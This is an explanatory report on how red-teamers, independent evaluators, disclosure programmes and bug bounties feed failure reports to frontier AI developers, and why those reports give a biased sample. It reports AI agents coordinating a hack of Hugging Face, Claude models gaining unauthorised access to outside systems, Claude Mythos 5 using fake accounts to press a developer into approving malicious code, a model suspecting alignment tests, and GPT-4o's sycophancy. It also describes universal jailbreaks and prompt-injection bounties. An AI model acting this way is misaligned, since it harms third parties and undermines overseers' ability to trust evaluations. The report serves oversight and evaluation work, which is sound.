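# How outside testers and bug reporters inform frontier AI developers, and how reliance on a few reporters distorts the picture

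## How a failure report reaches an AI developer

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models, test them, and release them to the public and to other businesses. Testing never catches every failure. Security researchers, academics, hobbyists, journalists and ordinary users find others, and some of them tell the company. A developer learns a good part of what it knows about its own model's misbehaviour from these reports. How far it can rely on them depends on who the reporters are, what they tried, and which of their findings reached the company.

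### Why developers cannot find every flaw themselves

A chatbot accepts any text. A message of twenty words from a vocabulary of ten thousand has 10^80 possible forms, and although most are gibberish, no test set covers more than a tiny fraction of the rest. One trial also can't establish how a model handles a given message, because models usually choose their words partly at random. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, gives this as one reason why tests before release are inherently limited, since the same input can produce subtly or even vastly different behaviour. If a model gives a bad answer once in a hundred tries, a tester who asks ten times has about a 90% chance of missing it, and needs roughly 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

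Many businesses also build products on the same model, each adding its own instructions, tools and documents. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how a model may finish a long task with one software setup but never complete it with a simpler one. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes, and which people reach through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Tests of the bare model therefore examine something many of its users never encounter.

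People also use models in ways nobody planned. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this got past the company's checks. The automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update beforehand liked it. Some in-house expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no test before launch measured sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and the company went ahead. It completed the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday early use had made the problem clear, and on Monday staff began a full rollback. OpenAI acknowledged that people had started to bring ChatGPT deeply personal questions, a use it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.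 Thumbs-up ratings, which the company had used in training, had probably made the problem worse, because users can favour agreeable answers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

### Flaws, incidents and who does the testing

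Longpre and colleagues define four terms, of which "flaw" is the broadest. A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not anyone has come to harm. An incident is a real event in which the system caused harm, loss or a policy violation. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers tend to say "hazard", while security people, who have an attacker in mind, tend to say "vulnerability".

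A pharmacy's chatbot that sometimes tells parents the wrong dose of a child's fever medicine has a flaw from the day it goes live. If a parent gives that dose and the child falls ill, there is also an incident.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel sort testing by its distance from the developer. First-party testers are the developer's own staff, second-party testers are outsiders under contract, and third-party testers have no contract with the developer. Some cases are hard to classify, and companies use the terms differently. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "third party" for outside organisations that sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's approval before they publish. OpenAI offers to pay them, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results. On Longpre and Appel's scale, these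 organisations are second-party because they are under contract. They give up some freedom to say what they found in exchange for valuable access, such as to early versions of a model or versions with fewer safeguards.

### The routes in

Findings from outside arrive by roughly eight routes:

- Contracted red-teamers, whom a developer engages to make its model misbehave on purpose, often work before release and under confidentiality.
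- Independent evaluators choose their own tests and their own moment to publish, though under Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that non-profit generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first and the public within 60 days.
- Bug bounties pay outsiders for valid reports within a published scope, and Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, put OpenAI's new top reward at nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws.
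- Disclosure inboxes, which may be a web form or just an email address, take reports from people who are not after a reward.
- Public competitions set many entrants the same task of breaking a model's safeguards and give prizes to those who manage it.
- In-product feedback, usually a thumbs-down button with a short form behind it, asks the least effort of the person reporting.
- Social media carries screenshots of odd or alarming conversations, whether or not the user has also told the developer.
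- The press picks up cases that have already done visible damage, often by way of a lawsuit or a regulator.

Software companies have had most of these routes for a long time, and AI developers compare poorly with them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Appel and 32 colleagues from machine learning, law, security and social science, argues that in-house teams and approved contractors cannot match the breadth of real use. Outsiders could fill the gap, but many keep quiet. A company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, so even a researcher acting in good faith cannot rule out being sued over a report. There is also no shared system for passing findings on, and those who do report often tell only one developer. This is a serious loss because a flaw in one system is often present in similar systems.

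The paper's remedies, which come from software security, are a standard report form, legal protection for good-faith research, bounties that cover more than security, and a central body that routes each report to every company it affects. In *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Longpre recalls that software companies once did not want to hear about security bugs either. According to the article, AI had no system for reporting flaws. People either emailed the developer quietly and heard nothing more, or shamed the company in public.

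These critics are advocates, and several have since built a reporting tool of the kind they recommended. Their main complaint has also changed. By 2026 Longpre and colleagues could compare twelve reporting systems, some run by the big developers. They objected mainly that researchers did not know about the systems and that recipients seldom shared the reports they received. They still described AI as "decades behind" software.

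Reporting AI failures is only partly like reporting software bugs, because a software bug usually has a specific repair. Transluce treats the most severe safeguard failures like software vulnerabilities, but decides case by case whether to warn developers about behaviour such as sycophancy or manipulation, partly because some of it is an unsolved scientific problem with no fix in sight. Better reporting channels would not help much with such problems.

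### From discovery to action

Whatever route a report takes, it must get through the same steps. Someone tries something and the AI system fails. That person must notice the failure, judge it worth reporting and find a channel. The report must then be in scope, pass triage and lead the developer to act. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar funnel for public databases of AI incidents, in which people must detect a harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it before an entry can exist. A developer's process starts earlier, since testers can find a flaw before it hurts anyone, and ends later, with a repair.

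The pharmacy chatbot, an invented example, can illustrate the chain of reporting. The pharmacy rents its model from a large developer. When a parent asks about a child who weighs 22 pounds, the model sometimes, late in a long conversation, mistakes the pounds for kilograms and more than doubles the dose. The developer's testers asked about children's doses only in kilograms and in the opening message, so they never triggered the failure. One in a hundred parents who write in pounds gets the wrong dose, and the other ninety-nine would say the chatbot works.

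A parent who asks an AI system for a medicine dose may not notice a wrong answer, because she doesn't know the right dose and the wrong answer reads just as smoothly. If the label on the bottle reveals the error, she may follow the label and not tell anyone about it. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected posts on X about AI systems that seemed to covertly pursue their own aims, warns that less technical users may not recognise odd behaviour as noteworthy, and that many who do may not report it. Confidentiality keeps others from reporting, such as programmers who meet a failure at work and cannot share the transcript.

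She now needs a way to report the failure, but the page shows only the pharmacy's logo and doesn't name the developer. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 products that ask for feedback on their AI features and found that users could easily overlook the feedback tools or misunderstand their wording. According to Longpre and colleagues, even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a report, and developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds. People who find a channel can still have trouble using it. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a study of people who use AI companion apps, one participant got a "wall of legalese" from a moderator, who suggested the participant had probably attempted a jailbreak, meaning an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should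 prevent. Another participant couldn't post a report because of technical faults.

Suppose the pharmacy forwards her complaint to the developer's bug bounty. Every bug bounty has a scope, which lists the systems and kinds of flaw it accepts reports about. Longpre and Appel note that developers often limit theirs to security flaws, which would exclude a mix-up between pounds and kilograms.

With luck, the complaint instead reaches a safety team, where staff triage reports by validity, novelty, severity and owner. They type in the question and get the right answer, as they will 99 times in 100. The complaint does not give the model's version or the product it ran in, and most reporting forms have no proper field for either. A report can also fail because its reader does not see the harm. In *WeAudit* (2025), users wrote up harmful outputs from generative AI and other people were asked to verify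 the reports. On average, about 80% of verifiers agreed that they could understand why the reporter saw harm. In a few cases, most verifiers could not understand why, although the whole research team could. The researchers suspected, but did not test, that those reporters belonged to marginalised groups with few members among the verifiers.

A developer can accept a report without acting on it. In April 2025, testers found GPT-4o slightly off, and their doubts reached the people deciding on the launch. Those people gave more weight to good numbers from trial users and went ahead.

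### What the surviving reports represent

The reports that a developer holds are a sample, and people and procedures have done some selecting at every step. They are not a survey of the model's behaviour. As a rough formula:

accepted reports = attempts × failure rate × share noticed × share judged worth reporting × share that find a channel × share in scope × share that triage accepts

The developer wants to know the failure rate. It can count the accepted reports and perhaps estimate the attempts, but it has to guess the rest. Invented figures for one month show how much the estimated rate depends on those guesses. The first column covers the dosing error, and the second covers a safeguard failure that skilled testers were trying to provoke.

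| Step | Dosing error | Safeguard failure |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tries something | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| The failure appears | 400 | 400 |
| The person notices | 40 | 400 |
| They judge it worth reporting | 10 | 200 |
| They find a channel | 4 | 180 |
| The report is in scope | 2 | 162 |
| Triage accepts it | 1 | 81 |

Each failure happened 400 times, but the developer has 81 reports of one and a single report of the other, which concerns sick children. The steps don't each have to lose a large share of reports to produce a gap like this, because the losses multiply, as Mengesha and colleagues say of the biases in their own funnel.

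A lack of reports is also weak evidence. If the dosing error yields one accepted report a month on average, chance alone will leave more than a third of months with none (e^−1 ≈ 0.37). Reports can also rise without the model getting worse. If the pharmacy adds a large "report a problem" button and twice as many parents find a way to report, reports will double even though the model hasn't changed. Mengesha and colleagues make the same criticism of raw incident counts, which mix up people's readiness to report, the amount of use and the rate of harm per use.

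Researchers who use public incident records have warned about the limits of their own data. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news stories, and warned that sampling bias heavily affects its statistics. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, describes its totals as counts of reported incidents, not of distinct failures.

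One valid report proves that a failure exists, but finding out how common it is requires records of ordinary use, most of which the developer holds. *Scheming in the wild* describes its count as almost certainly below the true rate, but could not estimate the gap without the developers' internal monitoring data.

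## Contracted red-teamers and independent evaluators

Most outsiders who report a failure have seen only a model's answers. A developer can give a few people more access, letting them test unreleased versions, read the model's written reasoning or look through company records. Some are red-teamers, who give the developer examples of misbehaviour. Others are evaluators, who try to answer a broader question, such as how much a model would help a novice with dangerous biology. Both groups usually accept limits on what they may publish, and the developer usually decides whether they get access.

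### How an outside evaluation runs

Before a model is released, outsiders can test it only with the developer's consent, so the developer chooses the testers. Once the model is on sale, anyone can test it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates the most capable models, had already measured many Claude models for other purposes when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors that the companies select.

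The two sides then agree on the kind of work. OpenAI's 2025 account of external testing describes three kinds. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to an early version of a model. In a methodology review, outsiders check experiments the company has run. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI staff had retrained the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI chose a review because few organisations outside the big labs could have repeated these experiments. The reviewers spent several weeks on the methods and results, and OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. The third kind is expert probing. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI asked specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version that refused nothing, and to score how much the model would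 help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

Besides OpenAI's right to approve publications, the contract specifies what testers must keep secret. In excerpts that OpenAI has published, the outputs of unreleased models are confidential, including those of individual versions and snapshots. A tester who finds a failure in an early snapshot may therefore have to keep it secret even after the finished model is released. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial work on versions already available to the public.

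Developers supply a model with or without its safeguards, depending on what is being tested. Testers want the safeguards off when they measure what a model can do, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, but they leave the safeguards on when they test whether they withstand attack. OpenAI gave both versions to organisations that tested GPT-5 for biology and cybersecurity and, where testers needed it, kept no record of their queries.

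Time and money limit what testers find. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, raised the computing budget in one cybersecurity evaluation from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top budget. OpenAI argued in its 2026 playbook that evaluators should present such a score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

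At the end of testing, the developer receives scores, written findings or a set of failures to reproduce. OpenAI wants evaluators to state the exact system and budget they tested, and how they checked for misleading results. METR's test of GPT-5.4 shows why. At first the model seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. METR staff then read the successful runs, found that some of its credit came from shortcuts, and lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

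The last step is publication. OpenAI's review covers factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, and the company regularly includes a summary in the system card, a document it publishes with a new model.

### What deeper access adds

A tester who can only query a model sees just its answers, which may not be enough to rule out a failure. Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models, tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when it understood that high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly almost every time. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and found at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison runs. A tester who saw only the answers would have counted all the samples as reassuring, although fewer than half show how GPT-5.5 behaves when it gives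 no clear sign of suspicion.

Evaluators need some information that testing cannot produce. Before the release of GPT-5 in 2025, METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" about things that could make METR's results misleading. The answers raised METR's confidence in its measurements, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Such a checklist only works if the company answers fully and honestly, which is one reason evaluators want to see the company's records themselves.

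In the summer of 2026, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to independently investigate a hack by AI agents there. The agents had coordinated the hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, over several days on an unauthorised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers events from June 26 to July 13. Thumbs-down ratings and bug reports could not have supplied this evidence, because the agents' exchanges were on OpenAI's own systems.

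Developers can discover their own oversights while preparing material for an outside evaluator. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch. They noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, in the missing batch. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

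### Three government tests and what developers did next

A public institute doesn't depend on the developer for money, but it still needs the developer's cooperation. UK AISI began red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, with roughly weekly meetings and access to non-public resources. Its testers probed the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) credits this work with improvements to monitoring, product settings and the enforcement of OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also credits the American institute, CAISI, with concrete improvements.

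The same access makes it harder to estimate everyday risk from the findings. OpenAI says this access helped testers uncover failures that an ordinary attacker would find harder to reproduce. The company can fix these weaknesses before anyone else finds them, but counting them would overstate how easily the public could break the product.

UK AISI's 2026 test of GPT-5.5 was limited in a different way, because OpenAI supplied the malicious cybersecurity requests used in it. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked across those requests, even when the model was acting as an agent over many turns. The result is strong evidence against the safeguards, but it gives no information about dangers that OpenAI had not thought to include. OpenAI concluded that testers should imitate the strongest credible attacker within a stated budget, because an easier test supports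 only a claim about easier attacks.

During a UK AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would study the transcripts, and by late October both organisations had analysed the model's behaviour. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's news report *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they had become better at noticing a test. Anthropic would need to know which before treating the problem as fixed, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would score as well as one that had improved.

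### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Besides testing models, METR has reviewed arguments about them. Anthropic writes risk reports that explain why it thinks the danger from its systems is low, and METR checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion about AI automating research. Anthropic revised its argument after that review, and METR published the original review together with an updated one that anticipated the changes to the public report.

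The October 2026 review dealt with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its July 2026 models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. They based this judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have shown up.

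A developer should consider when such a verdict was made. If a model was judged safe because it couldn't do enough damage, that reason weakens as models become more capable, even if the conclusion was correct in July. A verdict based on good safeguards might hold for longer.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the broader access that METR later received. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none altered a conclusion.

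Two weeks later METR published the results of a much deeper investigation into how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had shared a private version of its risk report and extensive internal data. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its verdict was better informed than in October, but harder for readers to check.

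### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, while Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

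OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Transluce, on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge, because each evaluator gets access suited to a particular assignment. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work.

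Apollo's agreement is the most explicit about publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo can therefore use an employee's tip to decide what to investigate, but may struggle to publish it.

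The terms differ enough that "independent evaluation" on its own tells a reader little:

| Work | Access | Company's power over the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, August 2026 | Six days on the premises | Could redact | No further important redactions, except where METR noted them |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October 2026 | Internal risk report only | Could veto or redact | No redactions |
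| METR on Anthropic's AI research, November 2026 | Private risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose this | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people for four months, with models, training data and monitoring records | May request redaction of confidential information | Apollo plans two reports |

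In these four cases, the most restrictive terms did not produce the most redactions, though four cases are too few to establish a rule. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under a possible veto but had nothing redacted, perhaps because they had seen less that Anthropic needed to hide.

### The same few names

System cards would give an incomplete list of developers' outside evaluators for 2026, because much of that year's work concerned risk reports, incidents and training, and companies announced it elsewhere. Announcements and published evaluations from 2026 show that at least seven organisations worked with Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. METR worked with all three on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. UK AISI tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the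 consultancy Accenture worked with Anthropic, while Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce worked with OpenAI.

That makes ten pairings of an evaluator with a developer, and METR accounts for three of them. If METR has a blind spot, three of the leading developers may share it. But the tally can't show how much those developers rely on METR. It gives a six-day visit the same weight as a four-month one, and it doesn't count findings or the decisions they changed. It also leaves out contractors who weren't publicly named and any specialists who appear only in a system card. Google's single entry may reflect what Google announced more than how much testing it commissioned.

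A list of seven names also may not represent seven independent opinions. Redwood's contractor joined METR's investigation at OpenAI, so adding Redwood to the list would raise the count without adding a separate investigation. A shared supplier can also spread mistakes. All four of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents happened in tests that the same evaluation partner had built, where a misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet although its instructions described a simulation.

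Evaluators also depend on a small number of developers. An organisation that studies unreleased models from three companies loses a third of its subject matter if one company ends its access.

### Payment, access and secrecy

Outsiders inspect AI less rigorously than they inspect consumer products, company accounts or food supplies, according to Brundage (2026). Critics doubt that evaluators invited by developers can close this gap. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties to a client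 would probably have to step aside.

Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would pay Accenture for embedded evaluation, though Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Even if no payment depends on a particular finding, a firm with that much invested has reason to keep the relationship going. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have AI companies pay into a common fund so that no evaluator relied on a single client.

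Companies reply that evaluators can't learn much without confidential information, and that this information needs protecting. Anthropic argues that some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows the evidence to outsiders it trusts and has them publish reasoned conclusions. Two incidents at METR show that the security concern is real. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and, in May, tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

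A redaction can do harm even when there is a good reason for secrecy. Anthropic described its November redactions as an attempt to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Someone worried about an AI race and a company protecting its lead might both want that information removed, and a reader who can't see the evidence can't tell which motive was behind a given cut.

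The best evidence of METR's independence from Anthropic is that it keeps publishing criticism the company would presumably prefer not to see. It called one report inadequate and suggested that the company had missed its own warning threshold. An evaluator intent on pleasing Anthropic could have stopped at "risk is low". This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because outsiders see only what is published. In METR's pilot with four companies in early 2026, participants could leave without public notice, and METR held back some unflattering claims.

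Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and spot evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly. On her account, the Hugging Face investigation came fairly close to this standard, although METR did not share its prompts or code. The November assessment of Anthropic fell much further short of it because readers had to take far more on trust, even though METR had deeper access.

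### Minimum conditions

On September 18, 2026, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders published an open letter on how embedding should work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that no AI company should own or govern its evaluator, that the two should have no other significant business together, and that no payment or reward should depend on the findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with company staff. The signatories also want evaluators to be open about their methods, findings, access and terms.

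Practice departs most clearly from the letter on editorial control. Anthropic could have blocked the October review outright. Its terms for the November assessment were better because METR could tell readers when redactions affected the evidence behind a finding, but Anthropic still controlled much of what readers saw. Apollo's agreement goes somewhat further by ruling out redactions made merely because a finding is unfavourable. The condition of using several evaluators is easier to meet, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now work with more than one.

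The Forum had published a longer standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found large gaps in it. By his reading, its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and its rules let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance*, and has a stake in these arrangements because it is one of the four organisations that OpenAI chose in November. This does not necessarily make the rules lax, because a serious evaluator benefits from rules that exclude pliable competitors.

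Better disclosure forms could collect the missing information about jobs and donors. Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to resolve, because an evaluator who owns no shares, has no friends at the company and discloses everything may still want access to the next model.

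## Bug bounties and disclosure programmes

Few outsiders work on site at Anthropic or OpenAI, so most people who find a flaw have to report it through a programme that the developer runs for the public. Unlike a bug bounty, a disclosure programme doesn't pay for reports, but both have rules about which flaws count, who may take part, what proof a report needs and what the reporter may tell others. Bounty hunters tend to look for flaws that will earn them money, so the rules affect what they search for as well as which reports the company accepts.

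### OpenAI's safety and security bounties

When OpenAI opened its first bug bounty, it asked people to report problems with its models' behaviour through a separate form rather than the bounty. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, the company's reason was that such problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

The company has since partly changed its position. On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. Much of its scope concerns agents, which are AI systems that browse the web or take other actions for a user. OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injection, in which an agent obeys text that an attacker has planted, if the agent then does something harmful or leaks the user's private information. It also accepts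 reports of its agents doing something forbidden at scale on OpenAI's own website, or taking other actions that could plausibly cause material harm. The rest of the scope covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around its controls on accounts and automated use.

A prompt injection must work at least 50% of the time to qualify, which excludes hijacks that succeed only occasionally. The payments also favour flaws that are easy to reproduce and fix. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, researchers can earn up to $7,500 for a severe problem if it is consistently reproducible and they recommend clear steps to address it.

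Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI's examples are getting a model to use rude language or to repeat information that anyone could find with a search engine. The company may still reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition turns OpenAI's original objection to safety reports into a requirement. The pharmacy chatbot that sometimes gives parents the wrong dose would meet the first condition but probably fail the second, because a model's occasional confusion between pounds and kilograms may have no discrete fix.

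OpenAI's safety and security teams both triage submissions and can move a report between the two programmes, depending on its scope and who owns the problem. A report sent to the wrong programme therefore need not be lost. But reporters still have a reason to look for security flaws rather than safety problems, because security flaws can pay far more.

That gap widened in November 2026, when OpenAI announced better terms for its security bounty alongside a security exercise with the firm Cathedral. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the middle of the reward range for flaws of medium severity or worse has risen, on average, to more than four times its old level. A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of $30,000, four times the maximum that SecurityWeek reported for the safety programme.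 The base reward for an exceptional finding is still capped at $100,000, but bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.

Some bonuses go to well-documented reports, and others to people who reach the higher levels of a five-tier loyalty scheme. Short campaigns will have their own bonus pools for researchers who test newly launched features. These incentives should get OpenAI better reports and more attention to new code, but they also reward regular reporters most and draw attention away from older features. A rise in security reports after the change may only mean that more people are looking.

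### Paying for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, but they choose who may look for them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) invited applications from April 23. Participants had to find one universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer five questions about biological safety from a fresh chat without setting off moderation. Only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was in scope. The first person to succeed on all five questions would get $25,000, and OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success.

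OpenAI later doubled the reward to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6 to the programme. Testing of GPT-5.5 was to end on July 27, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope.

A contest like this gives a clear result, since a jailbreak either works on all five questions or doesn't. If someone succeeds, OpenAI learns that the safeguards in one product can fail completely on these questions. If nobody does, OpenAI learns only that the people it accepted did not find a working jailbreak in the time they spent.

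The original terms also did not entitle a second winner to the full prize, although there may be many more jailbreaks to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. These jailbreaks combined simple techniques that were already public. A developer that pays the full prize for only one jailbreak could fix it and never hear about the rest.

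Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty Program pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Accepted applicants receive a set of harmful biological questions and try to extract the answers despite Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system of filters that guards its models. Anthropic bases the payment on how detailed and accurate the answers are, using an internal scoring guide. Participants can submit reports at any time, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contest had a closing date.

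Anthropic also gives them free access to its most advanced model through a version reserved for this testing. The programme is partly meant to test whether the company's monitoring detects attacks. It could also let Anthropic count failed attempts, which is possible with few other reporting routes. Failed attempts matter because ten successes would produce the same number of bounty reports whether testers made a hundred attempts or a million, but the second case would suggest much stronger safeguards.

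Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may disclose that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need Anthropic's permission to reveal any jailbreaks they found (even resolved ones), the questions, safeguard details, information about the models or other participants' names.

Anthropic treats jailbreaks for cyberattacks differently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a newer channel for its model Claude Fable 5 that anyone can use without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Reporters are not paid, but they may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness.

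Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the channel after the US government reportedly got access to Fable 5 suspended over its cyber capabilities. The timing supports them, but pressure may not be the whole explanation. Cybersecurity also has a long tradition of publishing flaws after they are fixed, while people who work on biological weapons risks are more used to keeping dangerous details secret.

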